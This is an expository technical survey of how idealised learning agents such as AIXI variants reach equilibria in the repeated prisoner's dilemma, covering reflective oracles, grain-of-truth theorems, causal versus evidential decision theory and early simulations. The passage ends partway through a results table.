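Suppose output 1 means "cooperate" and a partner's program cooperates with probability 0.7. When asked whether this probability exceeds $p$, the oracle answers yes for $p = 0.5$, no for 0.75 and yes for 0.625. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the probability to within 1/1024. The agent never runs its partner's program, so the two don't simulate each other endlessly.

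Some programs never finish, so the probabilities of their two outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle then assigns the missing probability to one output or divides it between them. Its answers can therefore be the same for a program that never stops as for one that stops and outputs 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can determine which programs halt when it must work with every reflective oracle.

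Random answers keep the oracle consistent when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts it will do. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle about itself with $p = 1/2$, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $x$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.

- If $1-x$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then $x = 1$, and $M$ would never output 1.
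- If $1-x$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then $x = 0$, and $M$ would always output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so $x$ must be 1/2, and $M$ outputs each bit with probability 1/2. By the same argument, if $p = 0.8$ replaces 1/2, $M$ must output 1 with probability 0.8.

To show that one oracle can satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by two tables. One lists the probability of a yes to each query, and the other lists the probability that each program outputs 1. They then define how to update the tables. The probability of a yes becomes 1 if the queried program's listed output probability is above $p$, becomes 0 if it is below $p$, and may take any value if the two are equal. Each output probability is updated by following the program's computation for one more step. A pair of tables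 that is a possible update of itself gives a reflective oracle.

For the program $M$ that contradicts its prediction, this rule updates $x$ to 1 if $x$ is below 1/2 and to 0 if $x$ is above 1/2, so its graph jumps from 1 down to 0 at $x = 1/2$. If the oracle had to give definite answers, the graph would jump over the diagonal, where the updated value equals $x$. Allowing any value at a tie adds a vertical line at 1/2, which crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in Ky Fan's version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that such a crossing exists for all queries together.

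### From prediction to Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses its move with a single query. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let $u$ be the agent's expected payoff from a move, given what the other programs do. Let $E$ be a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{defect}) - u(\text{cooperate}) + 1}{2}.$$

The agent asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $1/2$, and defects if the answer is yes. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs divided by three, defecting earns 1/3 more whatever the partner does, so $E$ outputs 1 with probability 2/3. The oracle must therefore answer yes, and the agent defects.

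This calculation holds the partner's move fixed while varying the agent's own. Fallenstein and colleagues take this rule from *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it causes. An agent therefore defects even if its partner runs the same program, because the calculation changes only one copy's output.

They prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game and that, for every equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. So when a game has several equilibria, the outcome depends on the oracle. Suppose each player chooses once, for the whole repeated game, between grim trigger and always defecting. At $\gamma = 0.9$, as in the earlier grim trigger example, two grim trigger players get discounted totals of 20 points each, two constant defectors get 10 each, and a grim trigger player gets 9 against a constant defector,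 who gets 12. Grim trigger is the better choice if the partner plays it with probability above 1/9. The game has three equilibria: both play grim trigger, both always defect, or each plays grim trigger with probability 1/9. The same two programs, with the same payoffs, therefore cooperate forever with one reflective oracle and defect forever with another.

### A class that includes its own learners

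The agents described so far know each other's programs. Leike and colleagues extend the construction to agents that have to learn. They fix one reflective oracle and take every environment that a program with access to it can generate. This class includes all computable environments and has two properties that together give learners a grain of truth about each other:

- **It contains a mixture over itself.** A program with the oracle can combine the predictions of all the others, and the oracle assigns any missing probability.
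- **It contains its own best responses.** A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action and compare the actions with a query like the one about $E$, which also settles ties.

A Bayesian learner over the class therefore belongs to the class itself, so two such learners give each other positive weight. A deterministic optimal policy always exists, but it typically can't be computed even with the oracle, so the best responses may have to randomise. Meulemans and colleagues use the same device for decoupled agents, and use a variant called the reflective universal inductor for agents that also predict themselves.

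The fixed-point proof shows that the oracle exists but not how to find it. Leike and colleagues give a method that an ordinary computer can run. Their program lists all queries. At stage $k$, it looks for answers to the first $k$ queries, with probabilities in steps of $2^{-k}$, that are consistent with running the queried programs for $k$ steps. It then tries to extend these answers to stage $k+1$ and backtracks if no extension works. Each stage has only finitely many possible sets of answers, and at least one series of extensions continues forever, so the program eventually stops revising any given answer. The oracle and the policies that use it are therefore limit computable.

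### Thompson sampling in unknown games

If the learners must also discover the rewards, a grain of truth is not enough, because a dogmatic prior can stop a Bayes-optimal agent from ever testing a move. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. Their agent draws a hypothesis, follows it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of rounds that covers all but a small fraction of the discount weight. This fraction shrinks over time, so the horizon gets longer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon is 44 rounds if the fraction is 1% and 88 rounds if it is 0.01%.

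The agent needs to explore for long stretches because some partners respond slowly. When an agent with a dogmatic prior against cooperation first cooperates with tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat repeats the agent's last defection and the agent gets nothing, as it expected. Tit-for-tat refutes the agent's belief only in the next round, when it cooperates. If a partner forgives only after three cooperative moves in a row, an agent that cooperates for just one round will never learn that the partner forgives.

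The main convergence theorem applies to policies that are *asymptotically optimal in mean*. For such a policy, the expected gap between its value and the best value attainable after the actual history shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. If every player uses such a policy and can compute it with the oracle, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that each is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. Thompson sampling meets the condition, but Bayes-optimal policies in general do not.

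Like Hutter's theorem for discounted reward, this one compares policies only given the history that has actually occurred, so it doesn't rule out a Thompson sampler that sets off grim trigger's punishment and then defects forever.

The theorem implies that impatient Thompson samplers, those with $\gamma$ below 1/3, cooperate with a probability that tends to zero. An agent loses 1 point by cooperating now. Even if this made the partner cooperate in every later round instead of defecting, the agent would gain only $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ points, which is less than 1 for such $\gamma$, so cooperation is never part of a best response. In the example by Meulemans and colleagues, two impatient learners kept cooperating because they always made the same move and so never saw evidence against the copy environment. Thompson samplers draw their hypotheses independently, so their moves can differ, and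 a single mismatch refutes the copy environment.

### What the 2025 theorems add

Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor revise and extend these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The 2016 paper stated that its class satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for known repeated games, but it did not construct the required class of policies or give a proof. It also stated that players must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

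Wyeth and colleagues construct the class and prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to it in any computable, infinitely repeated game. As in that theorem, players know their own payoffs, see every move and play exact best responses to their beliefs. The grain of truth comes from two further assumptions:

- All players use the same reflective oracle.
- Each player predicts the others with a policy $\zeta$ from the class. For every policy $\pi$ in the class, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $\zeta$ gives every sequence of moves at least $c$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it.

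With probability 1, play then eventually stays close to that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The construction of $\zeta$ also works for simplicity weights such as $2^{-K}$, which programs can approximate only from below and which may add up to less than 1.

In unknown games, the players use Thompson sampling and don't need to know the payoffs or even that other players exist. But their priors must add up to exactly 1, and a program must be able to compute them to any chosen precision. The simplicity prior $2^{-K}$ doesn't qualify, because an agent drawing a hypothesis from it might never get one. The result therefore applies to agents similar to AIXI, but not to those with AIXI's usual prior. It is also weaker than the result for known games. At any late time the players are very likely to be playing $\varepsilon$-best responses, but occasional lapses may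 continue forever.

A more applied paper, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), uses the same kind of argument for AI agents that reason about their opponents. It assumes a grain of truth instead of constructing one, and proves that play approaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium along the history that actually occurs. The agents' beliefs about each other's policies don't have to converge, as long as their forecasts of play become accurate.

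### Cooperation still depends on the prior

In the earlier example, two learners with $\gamma = 0.9$ were unsure whether they faced grim trigger or constant defection. The outcome stays the same when they consider a much larger class of hypotheses. Suppose both now use the same oracle, spread 1% of their prior over all policies that use it, and divide the remaining 99% between grim trigger and constant defection.

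Suppose the 99% is split 20 to 80 between grim trigger and constant defection. Cooperating in round one is then worth at least $0.99 \times 11.2 \approx 11.1$ points. Defecting is worth at most $0.99 \times 10.4 + 0.01 \times 30 \approx 10.6$, since no partner can yield more than 30. Both learners therefore cooperate, which rules out constant defection. From then on each gives grim trigger a probability of at least 0.95, and they cooperate forever.

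If the split is 5 to 95, cooperating is worth at most 9.8 points and defecting is worth at least 10.0. Both learners therefore defect, and each becomes almost certain that its opponent always defects, so they defect forever. The 1% ensures in both cases that the learners can predict each other, but whether they cooperate depends on the other 99%.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for real players. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind. Without a shared oracle, the players could expect different equilibria. In the game with three equilibria, suppose one player's oracle selects mutual grim trigger and the other's selects mutual defection. The first player then gets 9 points, although it could have had 10 by always defecting.

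A learner can sometimes predict part of a partner's behaviour even if no hypothesis describes the whole. Kusum considers a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits need not follow any computable rule. A mixture built with a reflective oracle still learns to predict the even bits. Similarly, a partner might copy the agent's last move in every other round and behave unpredictably in between. However, Kusum's theorems are about passive prediction and don't determine how an agent should act when its moves affect what comes next.

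### Limit computability in practice

Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent must be limit computable to guide practical research, because ordinary computers can't approximate anything less computable.

A program's guesses at a limit-computable policy may take arbitrarily long to settle, and the search for a reflective oracle grows very quickly. At stage 10, the search covers only ten queries, but each has 1,025 possible answers, which makes about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers.

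In a repeated game, the agent also has to move before its calculations have settled, but the convergence theorems apply only to agents that act on the final answers. If an agent defects against grim trigger because of an early guess, correcting the guess later can't restore cooperation.

A fast method for answering the oracle queries of Fallenstein and colleagues' agents would also find Nash equilibria quickly. As *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes, no algorithm can find Nash equilibria in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PPAD are equal. This limit applies to methods that must work for every game. One equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is easy to find, because two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every discount factor.

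## Agents that treat their own choice as evidence

The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect even against a partner that runs the same program, because each holds its partner's move fixed while comparing its own two moves. But two copies of a program that doesn't randomise always make the same move. An agent that knows this can rule out the two outcomes in which their moves differ. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should use that knowledge when it chooses.

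### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays a single round against an opponent it knows is an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues trace the case to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1979 that defecting is still the rational choice.

Causal decision theory recommends defecting. The copy runs separately, so nothing the agent does can change the copy's move, and the dominance argument applies. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it learned that it had taken that action. If the agent learned that it had cooperated, it would be sure that its copy had cooperated too, and would expect 2 points. It would expect only 1 point if it learned that it had defected, so an evidential agent cooperates.

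Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, state both rules for an agent whose surroundings have a hidden state $s$. The agent can't observe this state, but the state may influence both the agent's action $a$ and its percept $e$. In the twin dilemma, $s$ can be the move that the shared program produces. The two rules predict the percept as follows:

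$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(e \mid s,a), \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(s)\,P(e \mid s,a).$$

The evidential agent revises its belief about the hidden state in light of the action it is considering. The causal agent does not.

Everitt and colleagues require the agent to have some doubt about which action it will take, because it can't condition on an action that it is certain not to take. Suppose the agent thinks the shared program is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that its own move will match the program's output with probability 0.99. Under the evidential rule, cooperating is worth $2 \times 0.99 = 1.98$ points and defecting is worth $1 + 2 \times 0.01 = 1.02$. Under the causal rule, the copy cooperates with probability 0.5 whichever move the agent considers, so cooperating is worth 1 point and defecting is worth 2.

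An evidential agent can also cooperate with a partner that resembles it less closely. If the two moves match with probability $r$ whichever move the agent makes, its expected payoff is $2r$ from cooperating and $3 - 2r$ from defecting. It therefore cooperates whenever $r$ is greater than $3/4$.

Neither rule derives this correlation from the players running the same code. Everitt and colleagues point out that the connection between two copies is logical, not causal, and that their causal graphs omit it. In the calculation above, the correlation came from the choice of hidden state and its probabilities.

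### The two rules in repeated decisions

When decisions repeat, an agent can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence. Everitt and colleagues therefore find two sequential versions of the evidential rule but only one of the causal rule. The three versions differ in the belief about the hidden state that the agent uses to predict its next percept. Here $h_{<t}$ is the history, $\pi_{t:m}$ is the agent's plan from now to the last round $m$, and $\mu$ is its model of the world.

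| Rule | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Causal | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t})$ |
| Action-evidential | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)$ |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t},\,\pi_{t:m})$ |

The history includes the agent's own past actions, so all three rules use them as evidence. A causal agent that has cooperated with its copy nine times may be almost certain that the copy will cooperate in the tenth and last round. But it assigns the same probability to the copy's cooperation whether it cooperates or defects itself, so it defects.

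The two evidential rules can lead to different choices when a plan covers situations that may never arise. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes people more likely to pet kittens, and a doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't treat its plan for a kitten it hasn't met as evidence, so it goes to the doctor.

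### Beliefs about a universe that contains the agent

Everitt and colleagues give their agent an accurate model of the world, whereas Meulemans and colleagues combine the action-evidential rule with learning. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* spreads its belief over *universes*. A universe $\lambda$ assigns probabilities to everything in the history, including the agent's own actions. The agent's mixture $\rho$ is the average of all universes, weighted by its current belief in each.

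To evaluate an action $a_t$, the agent first works out what it would believe after taking it:

$$w_\lambda(h_{<t}\,a_t) = w_\lambda(h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})}.$$

Universes that made this action likely gain weight, and universes that made it unlikely lose weight. The agent then predicts its next percept with the revised weights:

$$\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = \sum_\lambda w_\lambda(h_{<t}\,a_t)\,\lambda(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t).$$

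It does this for every available action, looks as far ahead as its discounting requires, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy an *embedded best response*. The calculation makes sense only if $\rho$ gives every action positive probability after every history, a condition they call a *grain of uncertainty*. A single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it.

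Suppose an agent considers only two universes, one in which both players cooperate this round and one in which both defect, apart from rare random slips. Neither player's move affects the other's in either universe, so the moves depend on each other only in the agent's beliefs. If the agent cooperates, it becomes almost sure that it lives in the first universe and that its partner is therefore cooperating.

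An agent can also predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about anyone else. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one set of beliefs about its own policy and a separate set about its environment, and observing its own actions changes only the first set. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled agent if its prior separates in this way, with the weight of each universe equal to the weight of its policy times the weight of its environment. Such an agent defects in a single round with simultaneous, independent moves. To cooperate in that round, an agent that predicts its own actions must also have beliefs about itself that are linked to its beliefs about its partner.

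### How two copies can learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues show the effect of such a link in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0$, where each agent cares only about the current round but remembers all earlier ones. Both agents have the same prior, built from a distribution over deterministic policies. Under this prior, both players follow a single drawn policy with probability $\alpha$ and separately drawn policies with probability $1-\alpha$. The agents are in fact identical, but neither knows this at the start.

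Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds when its opponent does the same. After $k$ mutual defections, the copy hypothesis has had to explain one draw, and its weight is $\alpha m_k$. The hypothesis of separate draws has had to explain two, and its weight is $(1-\alpha)m_k^2$. The agent's belief that its partner is a copy is therefore

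$$s_k = \frac{\alpha m_k}{\alpha m_k + (1-\alpha)m_k^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m_k}.$$

Now let $c$ be the probability that a policy drawn from those still in the running cooperates in the next round. Both hypotheses give probability $c$ to the agent's own cooperation, so by cooperating the agent learns nothing about whether its partner is a copy. It learns which policy it is following itself. If the partner is a copy, that is the partner's policy too. The probability that the partner cooperates is then

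- $s_k + (1-s_k)c$ if the agent cooperates,
- $(1-s_k)c$ if the agent defects.

The difference is $s_k$. As in the single-round calculation, cooperating is better when this difference exceeds 1/2, which is equivalent to

$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1+m_k}.$$

For example, let $m_k = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 2^{-k}$. Then a tenth of the prior over policies is on policies that never stop defecting against a defector, and half of the remainder drops out in each round.

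| Round | $m_k$ | Threshold for α | Belief in a copy if α = 0.2 | Belief in a copy if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.2125 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, both agents defect three times and cooperate in round four, when cooperating is worth 1.32 points and defecting 1.24. Their matching moves in that round raise each agent's belief that the other is a copy of itself to 0.82, and every later match raises it further, so they cooperate forever. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this belief rises towards 0.34 without exceeding it, so both defect forever.

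The agents learn from mutual defection that they are alike, which makes cooperation the better choice within a single round. They give later rounds no weight, so they aren't cooperating to avoid punishment or build a reputation. A causal agent with the same beliefs would defect in every round, even with $\alpha = 1$, because it would use the same probability $c$ for its partner's cooperation whichever move it considered.

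Decoupled agents that believe in the copy environment have the same threshold and make the same moves as embedded agents, but they cooperate because of a false belief. The embedded agents correctly believe that their partner is a copy.

The example also satisfies the grain-of-truth condition, because the class contains policies that follow any given record up to some round and then cooperate forever or defect forever, and the agents actually behave this way.

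### Equilibria for agents that reason this way

Mutual cooperation in a single round is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a device sends the players private messages, which may be related, and no player gains by departing from what its message recommends. Each player takes as given how the other responds to the message the other receives, so defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating after every message.

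Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. They build on the *dependency equilibria* that Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 2003 and on Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibria. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is an embedded best response to its own mixture, and the mixture gives correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. An ε-version allows these probabilities to be off by up to $\varepsilon$.

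The exact version needs beliefs about moves that a player is certain not to make. Meulemans and colleagues define these beliefs as the limit of beliefs that leave a little doubt. Suppose a player gives probability $1-\eta$ to both players cooperating and $\eta$ to both defecting. For every positive $\eta$, it concludes that if it defected, its partner would defect too. In the limit, it is certain that both will cooperate but still expects 1 point from defecting and 2 from cooperating. Both players then cooperate and see nothing that contradicts their beliefs.

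In an *embedded equilibrium*, all players know each other's policies and replace these private beliefs with a shared distribution $q$ over the universes that nature or a designer allows, such as universes in which all players run the same program. They use the true probabilities for moves that occur and $q$ for moves that don't. If $q$ holds the other players' actual policies fixed, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium. If matching moves are nearly certain under $q$, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium and mutual defection is not, because a defector would expect almost 2 points from switching to cooperation.

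The definition also covers cases other than the twin case. Suppose $q$ treats the players' choices as independent and gives each a 30% chance of cooperating. If both players in fact cooperate, each gets 2 points. A player evaluates defection using $q$, under which the partner cooperates only 30% of the time, so defecting appears to be worth 1.6 points. Mutual cooperation therefore counts as an embedded equilibrium even though $q$ contains no similarity between the players. Their choices appear linked only because the definition evaluates cooperation with the true probabilities and defection with $q$.

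The convergence theorem resembles Kalai and Lehrer's. If embedded agents have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and they know the payoffs and see every move, they eventually play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also have identical mixtures, their play comes close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium. Without identical mixtures this can fail, because some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium produces. The theorem allows both permanent cooperation, as with $\alpha = 0.2$, and permanent defection, as with $\alpha = 0.05$.

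### A universal predictor that includes itself

The example's class of policies includes the agents' own behaviour by design. A universal embedded agent needs a class that contains every computable universe and also universes containing agents like itself. Reflective oracles can supply such a class, and Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*.

The oracle in this construction answers questions about a single predictor $\rho$ rather than about every program. Each question has the form "After history $h$, is the probability that the next bit is $b$ greater than $p$?" The predictor $\rho$ is the mixture over all programs that can consult this same oracle, subject to a limit on their queries, so it predicts worlds whose inhabitants use $\rho$ to predict one another. A fixed-point argument shows that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior,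 though a prior may have more than one.

A reflective oracle assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, and these outputs distort the mixture. The reflective universal inductor leaves those programs out, but all agents that use it must share one prior, and each program must fix how many queries it will make for the next bit before making any.

That limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future. The agents instead plan over a growing number of rounds with shrinking error, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents have a grain of truth about each other and converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. The growth matters because, for some choices of universal computer and environment, agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead and then rely on predictions of their own behaviour never converge to a best response.

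### Why a simplicity prior links the agent to its partner

In the example, $\alpha$ was simply given. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal agent gets a link of this kind from Occam's razor. They measure how strongly a prior links a policy $\pi$ to an environment $\nu$ by

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

which compares the prior weight of the two occurring together with what it would be if they were unrelated. Zero means no link, and each additional bit doubles the ratio.

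They prove that for every universal computer, the simplicity prior contains pairs for which $S$ is as large as one likes. For example, a policy and an environment might both rely on the same subroutine, which takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing them separately takes about 2,000 bits, but a program for the whole universe can include the subroutine once and use it twice, so it takes only a little over 1,000. The universe's weight is then roughly $2^{-1000}$ instead of $2^{-2000}$, and $S$ is close to 1,000. The full proof is harder because a universe's weight is the sum of contributions from all programs that produce it, including ones with a completely different structure.

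### Whether the link is strong enough

The theorem doesn't establish that $\alpha$ passes the threshold. It concerns particular pairs, while $\alpha$ is the total weight of all universes in which the partner is a copy. The prior in the example illustrates the difference. If a policy has weight $v$ in the distribution over policies, then the ratio inside the logarithm, for that policy playing against itself, is

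$$\frac{\alpha v + (1-\alpha)v^2}{v^2} = \frac{\alpha}{v} + 1 - \alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $v = 2^{-20}$ this is about 52,000, so $S$ is nearly 16 bits, and $S$ grows without limit as the policy gets rarer. Yet with the same $\alpha$ and the numbers used above, the agents defect forever. A prior can therefore contain arbitrarily strong links and still never produce cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues argue more directly for a large $\alpha$, on the grounds that a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is true of any particular pair, but there are far more pairs of different policies than of identical ones, and their number makes up for their lower individual weights.

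Suppose each universe program starts with one of two instructions, "read one policy and use it for both players" or "read two policies", and the first is $j$ bits longer than the second. If the weights of all policies add up to 1, the total weight of copies is $2^{-j}$ times the total weight of separate draws, whatever the policies' lengths. The agents eventually cooperate if $2^{-j}$ exceeds the limit of $m_k$. With a limit of 0.1, as above, they cooperate after six mutual defections if $j = 3$ and never cooperate if $j = 4$.

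The shorter description of copies does help once the agents have ruled out most policies. Suppose the policy of always defecting takes $d$ bits to describe. After a long run of mutual defection, the hypothesis that both players share this policy takes $j + d$ bits, and the hypothesis that each has it separately takes $2d$ bits. The copy hypothesis can pass the threshold only if $j$ is less than $d$. Even then it may fail, because other policies also defect forever against a defector and add to the weight of separate draws. Both $j$ and $d$ depend on the universal computer, but constant defection is among the simplest policies, so $d$ is small on most natural machines and $j$ would have to be even smaller.

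### The causal theorist's case for defecting

A causal theorist can accept every probability in these calculations and still reject the evidential agent's choice. Everitt and colleagues summarise the usual argument, which is that an action under my direct control shouldn't change my beliefs about things it doesn't cause. On this view, cooperating with a twin is evidence that the twin is cooperating, but doesn't cause the twin to cooperate. Evidential theorists reply that taking an action gives information about hidden states if the action is more likely under some of them than others, and that a rational agent uses all its information.

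The parasite example favours causal decision theory. Petting the kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection. An evidential agent still refuses, because petting would be evidence that it is infected, and so loses the pleasure without becoming any healthier.

Evidential agents usually win more than causal agents in *Newcomb's problem*. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential agents take only the closed box and usually get the million, while causal agents take both and usually get only the thousand. An evidential agent takes only the closed box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, whereas the threshold for cooperating in the twin dilemma is 75%. In a 2009 survey of philosophers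 cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much it wins, and conclude that neither rule is the final answer, since each loses in one of these cases. By the same standard, the evidential rule does better in the twin dilemma, where two evidential agents get 2 points each and two causal agents get 1 each. If a causal agent could rewrite its program before the copy was made, its choice would affect both players, so it would give up anything less than 1 point to make the program cooperate. It would give up nothing for the same change after the copy was made. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in a version of Newcomb's problem where the causal agent pays $300,000 for a contract that penalises it for taking both boxes, but only if it can sign before the prediction is made.

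Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for adopting the evidential rule. The first is that it lets agents cooperate in new ways, which won't persuade anyone who thinks cooperating with a twin is a mistake. The second is that today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities, which the evidential rule uses, but don't easily support the interventions needed for the causal rule. The second reason is grounds to expect some AI systems to reason evidentially, but it doesn't establish whether they should.

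### Partners who are almost copies

The example also depends on the two agents being exactly alike. Suppose one agent has $\alpha = 0.2$ and the other has $\alpha = 0.15$, but they are otherwise identical. Both defect for three rounds. In round four, the first agent passes its threshold and cooperates, but the second needs one more mutual defection before it would cooperate, so it defects. The first gets nothing and the second gets 3 points. Each now knows that the other isn't an exact copy, and their prior doesn't include the possibility of an approximate copy, so both defect forever.

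Ties cause the same problem. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the two moves are equally good in round one. If one agent breaks the tie towards cooperation and the other towards defection, the mismatch immediately refutes the copy hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues assume that both agents share a fixed tie-breaking rule, so the agents' moves match.

Their general convergence theorem requires neither assumption, and agents with a common origin may well have identical priors. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of several AI systems running on the same base model. Even then, the prior would need to include approximate copies for cooperation to continue despite small differences between the agents.

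A partner can also be a deliberately altered copy, such as one that runs the agent's program for ten rounds and then defects in round eleven. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the agent has cooperated since round four and its partner's actions have always matched its own, so it cooperates again and gets 0 points while its partner gets 3. The agent can't prevent this by observing more closely, because a true copy would have produced the same record through round ten.

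An evidential agent can allow for this risk. Suppose that in a single-round game a fraction $d$ of its apparent twins are false and always defect, while the rest are true copies. Cooperating is worth $2(1-d)$ on average, and defecting is worth 1 because the true copies then defect too. The agent cooperates if fewer than half of its apparent twins are false. At $d = 0.2$, it earns 1.6 points on average by cooperating, but a false twin that meets it earns 3. If more successful programs are copied more often, false twins will spread until cooperation stops being worthwhile, unless agents can learn to recognise them.

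### When joint prediction fails

A further objection to predicting actions and percepts together is that the agent's hypotheses may not include a full description of its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study *joint AIXI*, the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent. It treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence, predicts that sequence with a universal mixture over computable hypotheses, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those predictions. Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them fully describes how joint AIXI behaves.

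Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result uses an environment in which the percept always equals the action just taken, as it does when an agent plays its twin. They prove that, for some sequence of actions, the joint predictor never becomes reliably certain of this pattern. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero, while the corresponding probability under ordinary AIXI's mixture stays above a fixed positive number. The difference arises because the joint predictor also weights hypotheses by how well they predict the actions. If no computable rule generates the actions, the hypotheses that predict them best may be wrong about the percepts.

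This doesn't show that joint AIXI would defect against its twin. The theorem doesn't establish how far the predictions fall short of certainty, and an evidential agent can cooperate even if it expects a match only 80% of the time. The theorem also assumes that an adversary picks the actions, whereas joint AIXI picks its own. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would ever produce a sequence that causes the failure.

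They regard reflective oracles as a good solution, because these allow the agent's actions to come from within its class of hypotheses. A smaller repair is to rescale the universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to exactly 1, the predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. An agent with a joint predictor repaired in this way would learn that its twin always matches it. But the guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, so an agent that has always defected could still be wrong about what its twin would do if it cooperated. Whether the repair also works for partners who randomise is an open problem.

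## Simulations and trained agents

In 2005, Poland and Hutter had a version of AIXI small enough to compute play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in simulation. This showed which moves a learner makes when it has to work out for itself how to play against an unfamiliar opponent, which proofs and hand calculations don't show. Their simulation is still the most direct test of how an agent of this kind plays the game.

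### The 2005 experiments

Poland and Hutter's Bayesian agent considers only opponents with one round of memory and plans up to eight rounds ahead. It uses Laplace's rule to estimate how such an opponent responds to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The payoffs are unknown at first, and until the agent has seen them all, it allows for a payoff of 16, although the real ones are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Poland and Hutter added this false payoff to make the agent explore.

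They compared it with a learner that uses *expert advice* and has no beliefs about its opponent. This learner chooses among 16 experts, each a fixed table that gives a move for every outcome of the last round. The experts include constant defection, constant cooperation and copying the opponent's last move. Most of the time, the learner adds random noise to the experts' records and follows the expert whose record is then best. Otherwise it picks an expert at random.

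Because the Bayesian agent learns fast, its matches lasted 100 rounds, while those with the expert-advice learner lasted 20,000. The opponents included tit-for-tat and two stricter versions, which start by defecting and cooperate only after the agent has cooperated two or three times in a row.

| Opponent | Bayesian agent | Expert-advice learner |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Soon cooperates | Cooperates eventually |
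| Version that needs two cooperative moves | Soon cooperates | Cooperates eventually |
| Version that needs three | Does not learn to cooperate | Cooperates eventually |
| Another learner of the same kind | Does not learn correctly | Usually mutual defection |
| The other kind of learner | Mostly mutual defection | Mostly mutual defection |

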